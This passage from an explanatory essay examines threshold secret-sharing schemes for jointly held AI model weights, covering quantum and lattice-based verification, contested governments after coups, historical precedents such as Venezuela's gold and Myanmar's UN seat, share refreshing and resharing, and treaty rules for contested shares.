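Anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can break Schoenmakers's scheme without help from any key-holder. The dealer's first commitment in the example was 9. Anyone who works out that 9 is 2⁵ can compute the secret, 3⁵ = 13. With numbers of the size used in practice, no ordinary computer can find the exponent, but a large enough quantum computer could, using Shor's algorithm.

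This is a loss compared with Shamir's original scheme, in which a share delivered by hand reveals nothing, however powerful the thief's computer. Schoenmakers accepts the loss because nobody can publicly verify a message sent over a private channel. For model weights, the danger is that an intelligence service copies the record and the encrypted file today and decrypts them in fifteen years. The model might be obsolete by then, but its weights could still help somebody build a weapon.

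Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing*, offer a version based on the mathematics of lattices. Its security depends on a problem called learning with errors. A computer can easily solve for unknown numbers given enough exact equations, but if each equation contains a small random error, the problem appears to be intractable even for a quantum computer. The scheme otherwise follows the familiar steps, in which states prove that their public keys are sound, the dealer proves that it encrypted consistent shares, and states prove that they decrypted them correctly.

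The first drawback of the lattice version is that it needs many repetitions. Schoenmakers's scheme draws its challenge from such a large range of numbers that a cheater has almost no chance of guessing it. In the lattice version, each challenge is a yes-or-no question, which a cheater can guess half the time, so it takes 128 repetitions to reduce the chance of successful cheating to one in 2¹²⁸. Nine governments that decrypt a few times a year could tolerate the extra work.

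The second drawback, harder for the founders to accept, is that the scheme needs a string of setup data that a third party generates. Whoever generates it might be able to build in a hidden weakness that reveals the states' private keys, so the founders would have to find someone they all trust or generate the string jointly.

Pham and colleagues accept these costs partly to avoid relying on an idealised hash function. The security proof for Schoenmakers's scheme treats the hash as perfectly random, and cryptographers have constructed protocols that are secure under that assumption but insecure with any real hash function, though most of these are artificial. The quantum threat seems more serious for the founders than the hash assumption, because replacing a weak hash function protects later proofs, but nothing can protect shares that a rival has already copied.

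The founders could reduce the quantum risk without the lattice scheme by showing the encrypted shares only to one another and the witnesses, and publishing just a hash of the record. A rival would then have to steal the encrypted shares before it could store them. Outsiders could no longer check the shares at will, but an arbitrator could still compare the record with the published hash and verify every proof.

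## Who holds a state's share when its government is contested or overthrown?

A valid proof shows that a decryption share came from a state's registered key, but not that the people using the key had the right to do so. After a coup or a disputed election, two groups may claim to represent the same founder. One may have legal title to the key share, meaning the right under the treaty to decide how the state uses it. The other may have physical possession of the key share, which is all that Shamir's scheme requires to compute a valid decryption share.

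Even the nine founders in MacAskill's design, all rich democracies, could find their governments contested. The president of South Korea, one of the nine, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, and parliament voted to lift it within hours. Three people then served as acting president before the election of June 2025.

### What one contested share changes

If nobody can use one of the nine shares, decryption still takes six, so any three of the other eight founders can block it, whereas blocking normally takes four. Each further frozen share lowers the number needed to block by one.

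A hostile group that seizes the share needs five partners to release the weights, while a group without a share would need six. In the table, each of the other eight founders is assumed to have a 10% chance of joining an improper release and a 10% chance of withholding its share.

| Who can use the ninth share | Chance of improper release | Chance of blockage |
|---|---|---|
| The lawful government, with the same 10% chances | 0.0064% | 0.83% |
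| Nobody | 0.0023% | 3.8% |
| A hostile group that joins any release and always withholds otherwise | 0.043% | 3.8% |
| Two rival governments, each with a copy and the same 10% chances | 0.010% | 0.54% |

If a founder had stored a spare copy of its share abroad, for instance in an embassy, rival governments could each hold one. The two copies count only once towards the quorum of six, but the other founders need only one of the rivals to agree, so a blockage becomes less likely and a release slightly more likely.

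A founding state can make its share harder to seize by splitting it among five domestic offices, so that any three together can use it. A coup that captured two of them, such as the presidential palace and the defence ministry, would still need a third. If each office independently had a 10% chance of being unavailable, there would be a less than 1% chance that too few were available to use the share.

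### Venezuela's gold in London

The Bank of England stores about 31 tonnes of gold for Venezuela's central bank and moves it on that bank's instructions. In 2019 Britain recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president in place of Nicolás Maduro, and Guaidó appointed his own board for the central bank. His board and Maduro's both claimed the right to instruct the Bank of England. Fakti.bg's *Делси Родригес поиска връщане на златото на Венецуела* (2026) explains that the court case was about who could give instructions, not who owned the gold.

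In December 2021 the UK Supreme Court applied the "one voice" principle, under which British courts accept their own government's statement about who leads a foreign state, so the judges did not consider who controlled Venezuela. Lower courts ruled for Guaidó's board in 2022 and 2023, but the opposition had dissolved his interim government by early 2023, and the gold remained at the Bank of England.

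American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Britain still did not recognise the government in the days that followed (Padinger, *Why Venezuela can’t access $4 billion in gold*, 2026). By September Britain was preparing to send an ambassador back to Caracas, but the Bank of England said it couldn't act until a UK court decided who had authority over Venezuela's gold account (finanzen.at, *Venezuela’s $4B gold stash closer to leaving London*, 2026). The Foreign Office said it was not a party to the case.

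The government and the opposition are now jointly seeking the gold's release. The latest account, The Rio Times' *Venezuela Says UK Envoy to Visit on Gold* (2026), is an automated brief based on a ruling-party bulletin. It reports that on 27 November the gold was still in London and a commission with three members from each side planned to travel there. By then, the dispute had lasted more than seven years.

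### Afghanistan at the IMF and Myanmar at the UN

On 18 August 2021, three days after the Taliban entered Kabul, the IMF froze Afghanistan's access to IMF funds because governments had not agreed on whom to recognise. The freeze covered about $450 million in new reserves due the following week. In such cases the IMF follows the view of members that hold a majority of its votes. Russia became the first state to formally recognise the Taliban government in July 2025, but it has less than 3% of the votes. As of 2025 the IMF had not restored Afghanistan's access.

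The IMF's freeze on official dealings with Venezuela lasted seven years, until April 2026, Finanzen.at reports. According to Padinger, Venezuela then obtained $346 million of its own reserves to pay for earthquake repairs.

In 1950, when governments in Beijing and Taipei both claimed to represent China, the UN General Assembly adopted a vague test for disputes between rival governments. *Recognition by the United Nations of the Representation of a Member State* recommends judging them by the purposes and principles of the UN Charter and "the circumstances of each case". Taipei kept China's seat until 1971.

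An earlier draft was more specific. United Nations records list its four criteria:

- effective authority over the national territory
- the general consent of the population
- the ability and willingness to meet the state's international obligations
- respect for human rights

A junta might satisfy the first of these and fail the other three. A treaty on model weights would have to specify which counts most. A test of effective control would give the share to whoever won a coup, while a test of consent could give it to an exiled government that had no access to the vault.

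Myanmar's UN seat has been in dispute since the army overthrew the elected government in February 2021. Its ambassador in New York, Kyaw Moe Tun, denounced the coup and refused to leave his post. That December the nine-member UN Credentials Committee (2021) put off its decision on both Myanmar and Afghanistan without a vote. The General Assembly accepted this, so the deposed governments' ambassadors kept their seats, as UN News' *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats* reported. The committee deferred both decisions again in 2022, along with one on rival claims to Libya's seat, according to Dawn's *Taliban admin, Myanmar junta not allowed into UN*.

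Kyaw Moe Tun still held Myanmar's UN seat in December 2026, after the credentials committee again deferred its decision, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026). That year's committee included China and Russia, which arm the military-backed government, and the United States, which has sanctioned dozens of its leaders. Deferral lets the committee avoid choosing between the two claimants. Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), a statement by 191 organisations, calls the result a public rejection of the military's leader, while Myanmar's foreign ministry calls it "merely a temporary arrangement", according to Arab News' *Myanmar says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision*.

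The ministry also accuses the ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, of misusing the mission's building in New York. If Myanmar had kept a spare key share there, the exiled side would now have one copy and the military the other. An official who held such a spare could expect pressure. *Myanmar government revokes status and seeks action against UN envoy*, in The Straits Times, reports that the government in Myanmar is seeking legal action against Kyaw Moe Tun through INTERPOL and other channels.

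In each dispute, an institution controlled what the claimant wanted and could refuse it. The Bank of England has the gold, the IMF controls its own accounts, and the Assembly decides who may sit in its hall. But no such institution controls a key share held in a colonel's own capital, so he can use it on the day of the coup if five other key-holders cooperate. Secured chips could reject decryption shares from a suspended key, but that would only stop the model from running on those chips. To prevent a release of the weights, freezing the colonel's share relies on the other founders keeping a promise not to combine their shares with his.

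### The Soviet seat and the Soviet warheads

A state can also break up, leaving several successors with a claim to its share. For example, on 21 December 1991 the leaders of 11 former Soviet republics agreed to support Russia in taking over the Soviet Union's membership of the United Nations, including its permanent seat on the Security Council. Boris Yeltsin informed the Secretary-General on 24 December, and Russia took the seat without a vote or an amendment to the Charter.

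Russia took over the Soviet Union's UN seat quickly because the other republics consented and no other permanent member of the Security Council objected. When Yugoslavia broke up, the General Assembly decided in 1992 that Serbia and Montenegro could not automatically continue its membership. They joined as a new member in 2000.

Possession of the Soviet nuclear weapons took much longer to settle. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine gave up the warheads in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and the last ones left in 1996. A key share has no separate launch code, so a breakaway region that captured the vault could use the share immediately.

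The founders could avoid most of this by naming a successor in the treaty. If Scotland left the United Kingdom, for example, the treaty could give the share to the government in London, which could keep every copy in England.

### Refreshing the shares

If enough founders cooperate, they can make a seized share nearly useless without changing the key. The method builds on proactive secret sharing, which Amir Herzberg and colleagues introduced in 1995. In that scheme, the holders replace all their shares at regular intervals, so a thief has to steal m of them within one interval.

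In the earlier example, any two of three states can recover the key 5 from the line 5 + 3x (mod 11), and their shares are 8, 0 and 3. They refresh them as follows:

1. Each state picks a random line that equals 0 at x = 0, and sends each state the value of that line at the state's number. If the three lines are 2x, 4x and x, they add up to 7x, so States 1, 2 and 3 receive totals of 7, 3 and 10.
2. Each state adds its total to its old share. The new shares are 4, 3 and 2.
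3. Each state deletes its old share.

The new shares lie on the line 5 + 10x, so the key is still 5. A thief who stole State 1's old share, 8, and State 2's new share, 3, would draw the wrong line and get a key of 2.

### Resharing to a new group

Refreshing the shares leaves every holder in place, including the colonel. To leave him out, the founders need resharing, which can also change the threshold. Suppose State 2 has had a coup, and States 1 and 3 want to replace it with State 4. The threshold is two, so these two old holders are enough. Starting from the original shares:

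1. State 1 treats its own share, 8, as a secret and splits it with a new line, say 8 + 2x. It keeps the value 10 and sends 3 to State 3 and 5 to State 4. State 3 does the same with its share, 3, using the line 3 + x. It sends 4 to State 1, keeps 6, and sends 7 to State 4.
2. Each new holder combines its two numbers with the recipe that recovers the key from the old shares of States 1 and 3, which is seven times the first plus five times the second. State 1 gets 7 × 10 + 5 × 4 = 90, or 2 mod 11. State 3 gets 7, and State 4 gets 4.
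3. States 1 and 3 delete their old shares.

The new shares lie on the line 5 + 8x, and neither state ever learned the key. State 2 still has its old share, 0, but that share isn't on the new line. In a six-of-nine scheme, six old holders would have to take part.

### Why deletion is the weak point

Nobody can verify that a state has deleted its old share, because a 32-byte share can be copied onto a slip of paper. If State 3 secretly kept its old share of 3, it and State 2 could still recover the key from 3 and 0. Any six of the original nine holders that kept their old shares could decrypt the old file, regardless of the new shares.

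Suppose the colonel keeps his old share and the other eight founders reshare without him. If at least four of the eight delete their old shares, at most five remain, too few to meet the old quorum. The founders can't check whether four have done so, but they don't need all eight to be honest.

Publicly verifiable schemes make deletion harder. Under Schoenmakers's scheme, each state's encrypted shares stay on the record, so a state can make an old share unusable only by destroying the private key that decrypts it. The same key decrypts its shares of every other model, so the founders would have to reshare all those models before any state destroyed its key. A group that seizes a state's private key also gains that state's share of every model so far.

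Re-encrypting the weights under a new key would keep the colonel out only if the founders could find and destroy every copy of the old file, because the old key still opens it. The founders may have put a copy in every member state to protect access, including one in the colonel's capital.

New models are much easier to protect because the founders can exclude the seized private key when they deal each model's shares. The colonel's old share matters less as older models become obsolete, although their weights could still be dangerous.

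### What a treaty could do with the share

A treaty could freeze a contested share, reassign it by vote, place it in trust, or lower the threshold automatically. The figures use the same 10% chances as before and assume the old share is out of use.

| Rule | Shares needed afterwards | Founders able to block | Chance of improper release | Chance of blockage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the share | 6 of 8 | 3 | 0.0023% | 3.8% |
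| Reassign it to a new holder | 6 of 9 | 4 | 0.0064% | 0.83% |
| Hold it in trust | 6 of 9, if the trustee may contribute | 3 or 4, depending on the trustee | Depends on the trustee | Depends on the trustee |
| Lower the threshold by one | 5 of 8 | 4 | 0.043% | 0.50% |

Freezing a contested government's share is the natural first response, but hostile members could easily provoke a freeze by recognising a rival claimant. Britain recognised Guaidó although he never controlled Venezuela. If three founders could freeze a share by declaring a government contested, they could block any decryption by freezing an opponent's share and withholding their own. The treaty should therefore require at least four founders to impose a freeze, since four can already block decryption by withholding their own shares.

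Four founders could still keep an unwelcome member out for years, because they would have no reason to settle the dispute. An expiry date on the exclusion would protect that member, but it would also give the share back to a real usurper who waited.

Reassigning the share by vote would restore the original numbers, but the voters could choose a holder they liked. According to United Nations minutes, a delegate named Voyna made the same objection in 1950 to the four-part test for UN seats, arguing that it was meant to legitimise interference in other countries. Six founders could call a member's election fraudulent and give its share to an exile of their choosing, or to another country. They could do this even if the treaty didn't allow it, because any six can reshare. A founder would need at least three reliable allies to stop them.

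The founders could reduce this risk by allowing reassignment only within the same state. On joining, each member would submit a ranked list of its own offices that could take over its share, perhaps a constitutional court followed by the speaker of parliament. The other members would then decide only whether the current holder had lost control of the share, not who deserved to govern. An incumbent government could fill the list with loyalists, but it could also choose a loyalist as the original key-holder.

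A trust has some precedent. In 2022 the United States moved $3.5 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves into a foundation in Geneva, which had paid out nothing by early 2025. In September, Venezuelan negotiators discussed a plan to move the gold to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Rodríguez's government would have legal control but could not sell it immediately. An opposition figure said it would be "supervised and restricted", according to finanzen.at.

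The effect of placing a key share in trust depends on the trustee's instructions. A trustee that never contributes the share has the same effect as a freeze. One that contributes whenever five other founders do has the same effect as a threshold of five. Only a trustee that uses its own judgement has an effect that a freeze or a different threshold would not, and then whoever picks the trustee may in effect gain a second share. If the trustee followed Washington's wishes, for example, the United States could block a decryption with two partners instead of three.

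The trustee would also need a working share, which the usurpers would be unlikely to hand over. The other founders could create one by resharing, or each state could deposit a spare with a trustee when it joined. No trustee should hold spares for many founders, because one with six could decrypt the weights alone.

Lowering the threshold protects best against blockage but is also the easiest rule to abuse. Under the weakest-path rule, if five founders could declare an opponent's government contested, the real threshold for release would be five from the start.

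The change couldn't be fully automatic, because turning a six-of-nine scheme into a five-of-eight one requires six of the old shares. The founders could prepare for it by dealing an extra share and giving it to somebody to publish after a coup, but that person could publish it early. On the table's figures, five-of-eight is better than six-of-eight only if one thinks a release is less than 81 times as bad as a blockage.

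All four rules assume a rival claimant or a break in the line of government. They work poorly when an elected leader stays in office by cancelling the next election, because that leader has both possession and, at least at first, a recognised title. Forethought's note lists preventing the leading country from sliding into dictatorship as one of the two main reasons for an international project, so this case is important to the project's design. The treaty could freeze a member's share if a required election was a year overdue. A missed election would be harder to fake than a dispute over recognition. But the United States would have to agree to the clause, and it has usually resisted letting foreign bodies judge how it governs itself.
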